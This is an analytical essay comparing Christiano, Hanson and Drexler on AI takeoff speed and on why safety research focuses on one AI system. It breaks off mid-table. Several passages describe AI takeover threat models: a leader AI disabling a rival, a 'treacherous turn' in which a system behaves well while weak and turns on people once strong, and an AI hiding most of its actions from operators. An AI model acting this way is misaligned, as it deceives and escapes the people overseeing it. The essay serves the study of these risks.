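# Takeoff beliefs and the focus on a single AI system: Christiano, Hanson and Drexler compared

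## Takeoff, and what it means to study one AI system

AI safety researchers study how people can build and use powerful AI systems without those systems causing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of the technical work studies a simplified case with one AI system and one person or group it should serve. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020) observed that much of the research cited as relevant to catastrophic risk from AI dealt primarily with this case. A common explanation is that researchers expected one AI system to suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler all rejected that forecast. Hanson went on to write about economies and institutions, and Drexler about collections of AI services. Christiano kept writing about one overseer and one assistant, which is puzzling if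 the forecast is why researchers studied one system.

Christiano is a computer scientist who works on getting AI systems to do what people want. His best-known proposal for this is amplification, in which a person working with many copies of an AI assistant produces the training signal for a stronger one. Hanson is an economist. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) lists him as an associate professor at George Mason University. His book *The Age of Em* describes an economy in which "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains, do most of the work. Drexler is an engineer who first became known for his writing on nanotechnology. His main work on AI is a model he calls comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which advanced AI consists of many services that each perform certain tasks.

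Christiano only partly rejected a fast takeoff. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he still gave it a probability of about one third.

### Takeoff, foom and decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff is the transition from AI with modest influence to AI that transforms or dominates the world, a definition close to the one Daniel Kokotajlo gave in his writing for the research group AI Impacts. Writers roughly agree on this definition but measure the transition in different ways. Barnett (2020) collected these definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* because people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something other than he had assumed.

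Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which supplied much of the vocabulary, defines takeoff speed by how long an AI system takes to go from roughly human level to far exceeding the combined intellect of humanity. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Christiano uses economic output instead, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. A takeoff lasting a few years could therefore be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's. Ajeya Cotra similarly writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that even people who now expect a "slow" takeoff think only a matter of years will separate AI that can do all the intellectual work of scientists from a world that people today would not recognise.

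Foom, or fast local takeoff, is one particular kind of takeoff. The term became prominent through a debate between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, on a blog that they then shared. Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, sets out the typical case step by step:

1. A small team has one AI system, and both are tiny on a global scale.
2. The team finds a big improvement to the system's architecture. (Alternatively, the system crosses some threshold beyond which a larger system has abilities out of proportion to its size.)
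3. The improved system helps the team to find several more improvements quickly, while other teams and their systems improve much less.
4. Within hours to months the system does better than the rest of the world put together at some key task, such as innovating or stealing resources, and in effect takes over.

Yudkowsky originally attributed the third step to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system redesigns itself and the better version redesigns itself again. Barnett notes that Yudkowsky later suggested that foom does not depend on this process.

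For Hanson, believing in foom includes believing that one team, small at the start, could outpace everyone else, including the other AI teams. A person who believes only that machines will soon become much smarter than humans, and that a world full of them will grow far faster than today's, does not believe in foom.

Decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A foom would produce such an advantage, but there are other routes to it, and the holder need not be an AI system acting for itself. Cotra thinks that if one country developed advanced AI first, and its six-month lead in AI turned into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, it could probably impose its will on other countries. Drexler, in a remark quoted in Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, expects AI that could be strategically decisive in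 the hands of some group to appear before high-level AI.

### Abrupt progress and concentrated progress

People often conflate two questions when they call takeoff "fast" or "slow". One is how abruptly AI becomes powerful, whether in a jump or through a long series of useful but weaker systems. The other is how concentrated the capability is, whether one project ends up with most of it or many projects share it.

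Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) opens by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group ("fast takeoff") with an acceleration that is continuous and distributed, so the contrast covers both speed and concentration. AI Impacts reports that Hanson disagrees with the theory that AI will appear "very quickly and in a very concentrated ...", though he mostly disputes the concentration. Issawiki's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes him as saying that he never disputed that an AI-based economy would grow faster than today's, and that the issue was how fast one AI system could grow relative to the rest of the world. Barnett adds that Hanson has argued for growth so rapid that output doubles within months, so "slow" is a poor label for his forecast.

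Some measures of takeoff concern only its abruptness. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His estimate, according to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, is about three years. This measure doesn't depend on how many companies do the automating.

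Since the questions are separate, there are four possible combinations, and each has a fairly plain example.

Yudkowsky himself forecasts an abrupt and concentrated takeoff. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange, he mainly expects economic growth to stay near 5% a year until everyone dies at once. He accepts that the underlying technology may improve smoothly. But an AI system that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to wait, while one that could hide everything would have reason to act, so a small gain in ability could produce a very large change in the world.

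Progress can also be abrupt without being concentrated. If a university published a training method that made existing AI systems ten times as productive, and all the large companies adopted it in the same month, the world would change abruptly but no company would gain on its competitors. Critch and Krueger offer a similar thought experiment about people, in which, ten years from now, half of all humans can think a thousand times faster than they can today.

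Progress could be gradual but still concentrated, for example if one company stayed two years ahead of its competitors while all of them improved smoothly. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued by analogy with historical cases that such a lead could be enough for world domination even without a sudden jump. By "soft takeoff" he means roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, so a two-year lead would be worth 20 to 200 years of industrial-era progress. A few months later he realised that one of his key arguments had an important flaw. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he improved the original argument, explained the flaw and revised his overall view accordingly. The scenario is coherent, but its likelihood is uncertain.

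Finally, AI progress might be gradual and distributed, somewhat like the spread of electricity. Each year's products would be a little better than the last, thousands of firms would buy or build them, and no supplier would get far ahead.

That the questions are logically separate does not mean that the answers are unrelated. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, examine the relation in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem: whether one superintelligence will shape the future (a unipolar outcome) or several will (a multipolar one). Their simplest model has two AI systems, and the leader wants to disable the follower before the follower can defend itself. Let

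- *T* be the time that each system needs for takeoff, which in this model ends when the system is at large and able to plan an attack or a defence,
- *L* be the time by which the follower lags behind the leader,
- *A* be the time that an attack takes, and
- *D* be the time that a defence takes.

The leader can strike at time *T* + *A*, and the follower has its defence ready at time *L* + *T* + *D*. The outcome is unipolar if the attack comes first, so if *T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*. *T* cancels, leaving *A* < *L* + *D*. In this model, the length of takeoff (*T*) therefore has no effect on whether one system or several survive, but the lag (*L*) matters a great deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example with an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, in which a single winner is practically certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the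 same defence time, the probability of a single winner falls to about 0.3%.

The cancellation assumes that both systems need the same time for takeoff. More importantly, the model takes the lag as given, whereas a sudden, unexpected jump could itself leave competitors far behind. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. The discussion concerned a team with a budget of a billion dollars, and he pointed out that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would leave such a project with only a modest fraction of world output. For someone who holds this view, a forecast of gradual progress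 is also evidence that no single project will dominate.

### Three meanings of "single"

Critch and Krueger define alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI system behaves well in accordance with the values of another entity, such as a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. An AI system's principal is the person or group it acts for. Single-single alignment means making one AI system do what one principal wants.

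Critch and Krueger describe the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to one or more AI systems. The "single-single" part comes from their notation, which gives the number of humans first and then the number of AI systems.

| Notation | Humans | AI systems | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One | One | A woman has a program sort her email. |
| Single/multi | One | Several | A farmer runs a dozen self-driving tractors on the same land. |
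| Multi/single | Several | One | A town times its traffic lights with one program, and drivers, cyclists and pedestrians want different timings. |
| Multi/multi | Several | Several | Competing banks run trading programs on the same stock exchange. |

The last of these has already gone wrong on a large scale. Critch and Krueger attribute the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden, steep fall in the US stock market, to competing parties' use of trading algorithms.

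The table simplifies what counts as one human or one AI system. A "single human" may be an institution, provided that its members agree well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger consider it an open research question when this condition holds. They define an AI system even more loosely, as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. The farmer's dozen tractors could therefore count as one system or as twelve, and Critch and Krueger accept that both descriptions may be useful. The same ambiguity affects the comparison between Christiano and Drexler, because Christiano's amplification involves many copies of an assistant and Drexler's many services can work together on one person's task.

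The notation also covers only the parties to a particular act of delegation. It leaves out how power is distributed in the world around them. A multipolar world is one in which several AI systems, or their owners, hold comparable power. Bostrom's word for the opposite extreme is "singleton", a world order with only one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making. When people say that AI safety research has focused on a "single" system, they may have any of these in mind:

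- **One principal.** The research leaves out disagreement among the people whom the AI system serves.
- **One AI system.** The research leaves out how AI systems affect one another.
- **One centre of interests with no rivals.** The research assumes a world in which nobody else is strong enough to resist or compete.

A researcher can adopt some of these simplifications without the others. In a multipolar world, a thousand competing companies might each have their own AI assistant, and each company would face the single-single alignment problem of getting its assistant to do what the company wants. Conversely, a world government that answered to billions of voters who disagree and ran thousands of AI systems would be a singleton with many principals and many systems.

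Critch and Krueger expect that single/single delegation would not last long if the AI system were powerful. Outsiders would want a share in controlling it, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators would also have an incentive to sell copies, and other research groups would have an incentive to reproduce its abilities. Critch and Krueger call this prediction the multiplicity thesis. It concerns what happens after someone has learned to delegate effectively to one powerful system, so it is compatible with studying single/single delegation first.

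According to the takeoff explanation, researchers focused on one AI system because they expected a fast local takeoff. Hanson made a different claim in 2017, that foom was still the main reason for society to worry about AI risk now. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a LessWrong post, replied that Christiano did not think foom highly likely but still thought alignment work urgent. That reply is about when people should do the work, while the takeoff explanation is about what they chose to work on. The explanation's premise bears most directly on the third meaning of "single", since a foom by definition leaves one system more powerful than the rest of the world combined. It takes further steps to get from that premise to research on one principal and one assistant.

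## The argument that expecting a sudden takeoff leads to studying one system

Hanson wrote his 2017 post on foom to question how much society should spend on AI risk now, not to explain what researchers study. But his argument includes a step that the takeoff explanation needs, which is that if one system will overtake the world, that system's design is important.

### From foom to one system's design

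Hanson compares AI systems with organisations. Most firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals, and he thinks smarter too, yet they remain under control in most important ways. Outsiders control them through law, competition, social norms and politics, rather than by approving their actions in advance or examining their motives closely. People harmed by a rogue company can accuse it of breaking the law or stop dealing with it, and governments can adopt policies that hurt it. Owners who lose control of an organisation also risk losing their investment and facing retaliation. Hanson concludes that the rest of society can mostly leave organisations to manage themselves internally, and he sees no clear reason why advanced AI should change this. On this view, an AI system that got out of control would be mainly its owners' problem.

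A foom would be an exception, for the following reasons:

1. One small team's system outgrows the rest of the world.
2. The usual checks work because the rest of the world is stronger than any one offender. Here it is weaker, so the checks may fail.
3. If outsiders cannot restrain the system once it has grown, safety depends more on whether the team started from a safe design.
4. The rest of society therefore has a reason to care how this team designs its system, which it would not have with an ordinary organisation.

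Hanson later told AI Impacts that a foom would also force people to start early, because nobody could predict when or where it would begin or influence it once it had begun. He gave the example of a technology that people expect, on average, in two centuries. If it could arrive all at once in any year, it has a 0.5% chance of arriving next year, which Hanson accepted might be high enough to act on. If it depends on many small advances, it might take 10% more or less time than people expect, but it will almost certainly not arrive next year.

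Yudkowsky gives the initial design even more weight. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions from the 2008 debate with Hanson, he expects a self-improving AI system to eventually be able to guarantee its own later versions, after which its values will be permanently fixed. Its builders must therefore get the values right beforehand, and he does not think testing can guarantee that they have. Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage and form a singleton. He adds that people cannot assume it will share their goals, because any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In his view, humanity's advantage is that it moves first and can choose the conditions from which the intelligence explosion starts.

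These arguments depend less on how long the takeoff lasts than on whether anyone else can intervene. Yudkowsky wrote that a foom lasting two years would still support his conclusion. Hanson commented that if the AI system became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that the foom would still be local, and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

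### What else the argument needs

Hanson's four steps show why one system's design might matter a great deal, but they do not yet lead to a research programme on one AI system and one principal.

A foom does support one further premise, that people cannot correct the design by trial and error. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) finds that a discontinuous jump in one system's capabilities is crucial to the claims in Bostrom's book that trial and error will fail and that a "treacherous turn" is likely, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong. According to a summary posted under his article, if progress were gradual, people would presumably see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail.

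The argument also assumes that people can do useful work on the design before anyone has built the system. Someone could accept foom but reject this assumption. Hanson thinks useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs, and he asked AI Impacts to imagine people in the year 1000 preparing for nuclear war or social media addiction. Someone who shared both his pessimism about early work and Yudkowsky's forecast might try to delay the takeoff, and would have little reason to study any AI system.

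Foom does not support the premise that the system has one principal. If anything, it makes disagreement among people more important, since a single system would settle matters for everybody. Yudkowsky recognised this and wanted the system to act on the values that all of humanity would hold after reflection, combined where they cohere. He insisted that the programmers should not give it their own values. Hanson replied that this was still Yudkowsky's choice of values, and that many people would see an attempt to build such a system as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky's proposal in effect treats humanity as one principal, but he had to argue for that separately from foom.

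Finally, a researcher who believes that one system will decide the future might still study several competing projects. That belief gives reasons to study which team will build the system first, whether teams will cut corners to win, and how governments could prevent a race. One commenter on Adamczewski's article pointed out that concern about arms races depends on people expecting sudden growth to reward whoever moves first.

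Foom does justify studying a single system in the sense that a technical researcher can ignore how powerful AI systems interact with one another. If there is only ever one such system, ignoring those interactions leaves out very little.

### Why one system still matters without foom

Without foom, research on one system is no longer enough by itself, but it may still be necessary. A city with a million cars needs right-of-way rules, but it also needs each car's brakes to work, and an engineer can test the brakes on one car.

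Hanson's argument is compatible with such research. He says that people who introduce new technology into their organisations should consider the risk of losing control of it. A company with a powerful AI system therefore has good reason to study single-single alignment. Hanson objects to treating the risk of losing control as a concern for society decades or centuries in advance.

Others have argued that it should be society's concern even without foom. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* gives four reasons:

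- Property rights are unlikely to hold up if AI systems are far more capable than people.
- Aligned values are an extra constraint on design, and probably a costly one, so aligned systems might never catch up with unaligned ones that people had already deployed.
- AI systems' control of the economy may grow slowly by their standards but quickly by human ones, leaving little time for research.
- Superintelligent systems could probably manipulate people's beliefs and values, for example through very effective propaganda.

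On the last point, the post's author adds that without an equally capable and value-aligned AI for protection, a person would have no obvious way to keep their mind secure. The author is asking for one system that serves one person, in a world with many powerful systems.

The reason about aligned systems catching up concerns a gap between AI systems, while the other three concern the gap between AI systems and humans. According to the summary under Adamczewski's article, a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the most capable AI system and its nearest rivals, but Christiano's and Katja Grace's arguments depend on the gap between AI and people. The gap between AI and people could be enormous even if a thousand AI systems were evenly matched.

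In *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk*, Hanson discusses Christiano's scenario in which autonomous, profit-maximising companies become much more powerful than their human owners or law enforcement. He replies that without foom, most other organisations, including government and the law, would have similar abilities, so such a company should not find it much easier to evade regulation than companies do today.

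However, this reply seems to assume that the regulator's AI systems work for the regulator. In the passage Hanson quotes, Christiano worries that nobody has a ready way to make such a system represent its shareholders' interests, and a regulator would have the same difficulty. Hanson might say that the regulator needs only rough control, since he thinks people could trust an autonomous company to earn a return on their savings even if they would not trust it to run their charity. But some control of individual systems has to come first, and how hard that will be is an open question.

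### Three strengths and two levels

People who offer the takeoff explanation might mean that researchers would not have focused on one system without believing in foom. They might mean that this belief would have produced the focus whatever else researchers thought. Or they might mean only that it was one influence among several, along with, for example, the fact that simple problems are easier to state and solve.

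The explanation can also be a claim about an individual researcher, who studies one system because he or she expects a foom, or about the field's history. In the historical version, early writers posed the problem for one system because they expected a foom, and later researchers took over the problem, perhaps without the forecast. The field's early history fits this version. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues give the aim of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines smart enough to improve themselves quickly leave human intelligence far behind.

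These versions make different predictions about a researcher who rejects foom:

| Role of the belief in foom | Claim about the individual | Claim about the field |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | The researcher will not focus on one system. One clear exception refutes the claim. | The researcher may still focus on one system, if people who expected a foom had already posed the problem that way. |
| Sufficient | No prediction. Only a believer in foom who studied something else could refute the claim. | No prediction. Only a field that began with the belief but without the focus could refute the claim. |
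| One influence among several | The researcher is less likely than a believer to focus on one system. Testing this takes many people. | The focus should weaken as fewer people believe in foom, though habit may slow the change. |

Christiano, Hanson and Drexler all reject the forecast of a sudden takeoff, so their cases can't show whether expecting one is enough to lead someone to study a single system. Their cases are most relevant to the claim that a person must expect a sudden takeoff to focus on one system. Hanson and Drexler fit this claim, since neither focused on one system. Christiano appears to be an exception who focused on one system without expecting a sudden takeoff.

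A person can think a foom unlikely and still plan for it. A commenter on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* supposed that a foom was as likely as not, and that without one the evidence of danger would attract ten times as much funding. The commenter argued that people should therefore spend today's money on the foom scenario, because more reluctant funders could deal with the other scenario later.

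The reasoning also works for lower probabilities. Suppose that an extra hour of research is worth less the more research a scenario will receive in total, in inverse proportion. Let *p* be the probability of a foom, and suppose that the scenario without a foom will receive ten times as much research. Then, in the same units,

- an hour spent on the foom scenario is worth *p*, and
- an hour spent on the other scenario is worth (1 − *p*)/10.

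The hour spent on foom is worth more whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. If *p* is one third, roughly the probability Christiano gave to a fast takeoff, it is worth five times as much. Hanson did not accept this kind of argument, and answered in the same thread that even if things change fast, waiting makes sense as long as there is enough warning to move resources to the problem. The calculation also assumes that work on one scenario is useless in the other, whereas research on controlling one system would probably help in both. It shows that Christiano did not have to ignore foom just because he thought another outcome was more likely, but it does not show that he reasoned this way.

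### Christiano as a counterexample, and what people report

The participant who named Christiano in that 2019 thread took Hanson's claim to be about motives. Hanson replied that by "main reason for concern" he meant the best arguments, and that he was not trying to categorise people's motivations. The other participant said this had not been clear, since Hanson's post had included a Twitter poll about motives.

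Christiano is a good counterexample to the claim that everyone who thinks alignment work is urgent expects a foom. He is much weaker evidence against the claim that foom is the best argument for urgency, since he might be wrong. Hanson thought people in Christiano's position probably were wrong. He did not believe human-level AI was close, and he said that people in most research areas ask for more money for their own area, so others should not make a habit of believing them. The reply was that Christiano could probably earn more in another line of work and was spending his own money on other people's alignment research. This is some evidence that he was sincere, though it does not show that he was right.

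The same dispute recurred when Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, again identified a common fear about AI as the fear of foom. A LessWrong reader objected that the people who reported this fear probably also had many slow-takeoff scenarios in mind.

Some individuals say that the forecast matters to them. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* calls the claim that software could rapidly become overwhelmingly powerful "a huge crux", meaning that the conclusion depends on it. An unsigned comment on *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* more directly addresses the choice of what to work on. The commenter thinks that people who focus on worlds with a sudden takeoff, little time left and no alignment by default feel drawn to plans for one winning project, and that changing any of those assumptions tends to favour more collaborative solutions. This fits the version of the argument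 in which takeoff is one influence among several. But it is one person's impression, and a plan for one winning project is not the same as a research problem about one system.

The evidence about the field as a whole is ambiguous. Adamczewski reports that Christiano and Grace dropped the assumption of a sudden jump but still saw alignment as the source of the risk. Later researchers might have inherited the alignment problem from people who expected a sudden takeoff, or the problem might never have depended on that expectation. A commenter on his article gave some support to the second view. One of the early concerns on LessWrong, the commenter noted, was whether an AI system could keep its values stable while modifying itself, which has nothing to do with sudden growth. The commenter also doubted that people's arguments had changed as much as the article implied. Some people in 2010 surely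 thought that misuse was the main risk from AI, and the change may be that the AI safety community now counts such people as members.

### Who does the work, and when

Takeoff beliefs could also affect research without changing its subject. Buck Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, argues that they change who does the research. In a fast takeoff, the risk of an AI takeover looks much the same until late, so the people who already worry about it do a larger share of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, alignment problems appear first in weaker AI systems, and companies do a lot of research on them because they affect the companies' own products.

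If Shlegeris is right, a person who expects a slow takeoff has some reason to leave ordinary single-single alignment to industry. A company that sells an assistant will want it to do what customers ask, but has less reason to study how its assistant and its competitors' affect one another, or what happens to people who are not customers. By this reasoning, Christiano's forecast should have pushed him away from the problem of one overseer and one assistant.

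That conclusion depends on companies solving the most important parts of the problem, which they may not do. The writer who summarised Adamczewski's article doubted that people would fix misalignment early just because they could see it, since it might be hard to fix and a somewhat misaligned system could still be useful enough to deploy. Companies might also fix the faults that customers notice but miss a system's ability to hide its faults. A researcher who expected this could believe in a slow takeoff, expect a great deal of commercial alignment research, and still spend a career studying one assistant.

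## How far Christiano, Hanson and Drexler agreed about takeoff

Comparing Christiano, Hanson and Drexler can test the takeoff explanation only if they rejected roughly the same forecast. On the central point they did, since none of them thought it likely that one small project's AI system would improve itself until it outgrew the rest of the world. But they disagreed about how suddenly the economy would change, when this would happen and what kind of AI would cause it. Drexler also left open whether one organisation might control most of the advanced AI.

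### Christiano: weaker AI changes the world first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argues that the disagreement about takeoff speed is mostly about what happens before anyone builds a very powerful AI system. He expects weaker systems to have transformed the world by then. People who expect a fast takeoff think something will make those weaker systems much less useful, so they picture the decisive system arriving in a world that looks much like 2018.

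Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the intervals could overlap, every takeoff in a growing economy would count as slow, because an economy that doubled in the past year has more than doubled over the past four.

A doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. An economy that doubles every 15 years, roughly the modern pace by Hanson's estimate, grows by 4.7% a year. Christiano thinks that AI capable of producing, say, 50% growth a year will come before AI capable of producing 100%, and that the gap will probably be years rather than months or decades. He also warns that the whole process may take only a few years, so people could easily handle it badly if they have not prepared.

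The argument's two premises are that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI system would have almost as much impact. Christiano thinks that most technologies fit this pattern and that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception.

Christiano considers the comparison between chimpanzees and humans the best argument against his view. Their brains are similar, but humans have changed the world far more. If a slightly worse AI system were like a chimpanzee, it would be of little use, and takeoff would probably be fast. He replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for abilities such as doing science. AI developers will select for usefulness at every stage, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

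In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about the second premise. Yudkowsky argued that a precursor can contain 95% of the technology without having even 10% of the impact. For example, an AI system that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little, because design is no longer what delays vaccines. He also drew a different lesson from evolution. A small change to a brain evolved for a chimpanzee's problems produced an animal that could learn to build nuclear reactors, and he thought AI developers might come across a similar change. Christiano explained why chimpanzees may be a poor guide, but he did not show that companies will be able to put weaker AI systems to use quickly enough to transform the economy.

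Christiano's view also rests on economic history. In *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post, he listed how long world output took to double: 1,000 years from the year 0, then 600, 200, 100 and 40 years. He noted a slowdown since the 1970s but expected the acceleration to resume eventually, and sketched a future in which output doubles in 20 years, then 10, 5, 2, 1 and half a year. This path passes his test easily, because output grows about 2.6-fold in the four years before the one-year doubling begins.

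Christiano had little idea whether this acceleration would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. He guessed that the economy would be doubling every few years within about 20 to 80 years. A commenter objected that long-range projections by PwC and the OECD showed growth continuing to decline until 2050. Christiano called his extrapolation speculative, but less so than extending the trend of the past 40 years indefinitely. Kokotajlo describes soft takeoff as a greatly sped-up Industrial Revolution, which matches a forecast he reports hearing from Christiano.

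### Hanson: many firms and a very fast economy

Hanson's case against foom is mainly about how innovation works. In his 2017 blog post *An Outside View of AI Control*, he says that most of the value of innovation comes from many small contributions, and only a small part from big advances. Innovation may be somewhat lumpy within an industry, but not across a whole sector. Today's large firms and cities mostly owe their size to economies of scale and network effects. He therefore expects that an economy in which software does almost all the jobs could still have recognisable firms, professions, industries and nations.

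Hanson estimates that such an economy might still double every month, which would multiply output by 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096, in a year. This is far faster than the 19% a year in Christiano's test, but the two are compatible because Hanson's figure describes the economy after the transition and Christiano's test concerns the path there.

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) divides the past two million years into three growth modes (hunting, farming and industry). The economy doubled at a roughly constant pace within each mode, and each new mode grew more than 100 times as fast as the one before. If another transition followed the same pattern, output would eventually double about every one to two weeks.

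Hanson and Christiano both relied on estimates by the economic historian Bradford DeLong, but Christiano saw gradual acceleration in them and Hanson saw a few distinct changes of pace. Hanson also fitted a simple, continuously accelerating curve to the data. His three-mode model fitted better, with an average error of 1.7% compared with 10% for the curve, but it also has more adjustable parameters.

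He describes each transition with a formula for total output:

*C* = (*x*<sup>*a*</sup> + *y*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>1/*a*</sup>

Here *x* is the contribution of the old mode, *y* is the contribution of the new one, and *a* sets how sudden the change is. If *a* is 1, the two contributions add up. A larger value makes the change more sudden, and a value near zero makes it gradual. Hanson estimates *a* at 2.4 for the start of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and at 0.094 for the Industrial Revolution, in which farming and industry helped each other.

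The paper is about two decades older than Christiano's test, but its formula is enough to apply it. The growth rate of the whole economy is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight on the new mode is *y*<sup>*a*</sup>/(*x*<sup>*a*</sup> + *y*<sup>*a*</sup>), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Suppose that the old mode doubles every 15 years. The formula then gives the date when the first one-year doubling begins, and the growth in the four years before that date:

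| How sudden the transition is | Doubling time of the new mode | Growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling | Slow by Christiano's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the Industrial Revolution (*a* = 0.094) | One month | 2.1-fold | Yes, narrowly |
| Like the Industrial Revolution (*a* = 0.094) | 2.3 weeks | 1.5-fold | No |
| Like the start of farming (*a* = 2.4) | One month or 2.3 weeks | 1.2-fold | No |

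The final speed affects the result because, in this formula, a faster new mode also takes over more quickly. With a monthly doubling time, the extra growth from the new mode rises about 2.2-fold a year in the early stages. With a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, it rises about 4.4-fold a year, which leaves less time for a four-year doubling.

Hanson's own timetable also suggests that the question is hard to settle. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimates that if the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would start to double annually within three years of the first noticeable change. Within two more years it might grow a million-fold. A transition more like the start of farming would be even more sudden.

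Kokotajlo applied Christiano's test to the past by asking whether world output had ever doubled in some period without first doubling in a period at most four times as long. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. The same was probably true of the doubling between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, but the records are sparse. The Industrial Revolution is not among the cases he lists. Since Hanson treats both the agricultural and industrial transitions as precedents for the next one, his view of history allows for a takeoff that is fast by Christiano's definition.

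Hanson argues that economic growth would speed up greatly if people could make workers as quickly as they make computers, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. This wouldn't require a self-improving machine or depend on how fast machines became more intelligent.

Hanson compares the tasks that people do better than machines to land above a rising sea. If many tasks lie at about the same height, as he expects with ems (brain emulations), a small rise in the water floods nearly all of them. The technology can therefore improve gradually while the economy changes abruptly. On this point he is closer to Yudkowsky than to Christiano, who expects AI systems to have almost as much impact as slightly better ones.

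In the discussion of *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano called Hanson a central example of a slow-takeoff proponent. He said he disagreed with many of Hanson's more detailed claims, such as that things are messy and have lots of parts, and thought they distracted from the strongest part of the argument. The label fits Hanson's rejection of a single winner better than it fits his growth figures.

Another participant in that discussion said MIRI's dispute with Christiano was largely about whether systems nearly as good as human-level AI would come first. MIRI's dispute with Hanson, the participant said, was perhaps more about whether human-level AI would be a distinct software product invented at a particular time and place.

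Hanson and Christiano were also far apart on timing. Hanson's 2017 post puts AI without ems several centuries away. In 2008 he thought copying the human brain offered the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century, and one of his extrapolations put the next growth transition at around 2075. He found his model's dates less reliable than its growth rates. When he used only data up to 1900, the model gave almost the same doubling time for industry but placed the transition in about 2060 instead of 2020.

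### Drexler: recursive improvement without a self-improving agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts that AI could accelerate its own development and produce an intelligence explosion. He reasons that if advances in AI let people automate all human tasks step by step, the same advances will let them automate the parts of AI research that humans still do. These include designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network architectures and designing chips. The tasks are only loosely connected, and none requires a system that can do everything.

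AI systems could improve AI technology without any one system rewriting itself. Drexler regards self-transforming agents as possible products of AI development rather than parts of the process. Putting all the research abilities inside one agent would make it harder to build without improving its performance. In his CAIS model, many services together match or exceed the capabilities of a general-purpose agent, probably before anyone builds one.

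Drexler's takeoff could still be fast. His model doesn't depend on how fast people automate research or which tasks they automate first. He expects feedback to tighten as people automate more of this work, allowing development at a pace with "no obvious limits". He also thinks familiar risks, such as failures, misuse and economic disruption, may arrive sooner than people expect. Christiano's test can't be applied to his view because he doesn't forecast world output.

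Drexler's view leaves room for one group to dominate. He does not claim that many companies will share the gains, and improvement spread over many research tasks can still take place inside one company if it owns all the systems that do them. He says that automated research and development is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation, and that strategically decisive AI could come before high-level AI. Drexler and Hanson both reject the picture of one self-improving system taking over, but Hanson also rejects the idea that one small team could pull so far ahead.

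Drexler gives no date either. In 2019 he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time, but saw substantial reason to think that affordable hardware was already powerful enough for superintelligent-level AI.

### Where the forecasts differed

| Question | Christiano | Hanson | Drexler | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will one small project's system outgrow the world? | Probably not, but about a one-third chance of a fast takeoff | Unlikely | Unlikely, since a self-improving agent is not the direct route | Broad agreement |
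| How abrupt is the change? | Several years of very fast growth before output doubles in one year | Close to the borderline of the four-year test, and possibly more sudden | No fixed pace, but possibly very fast | They differ |
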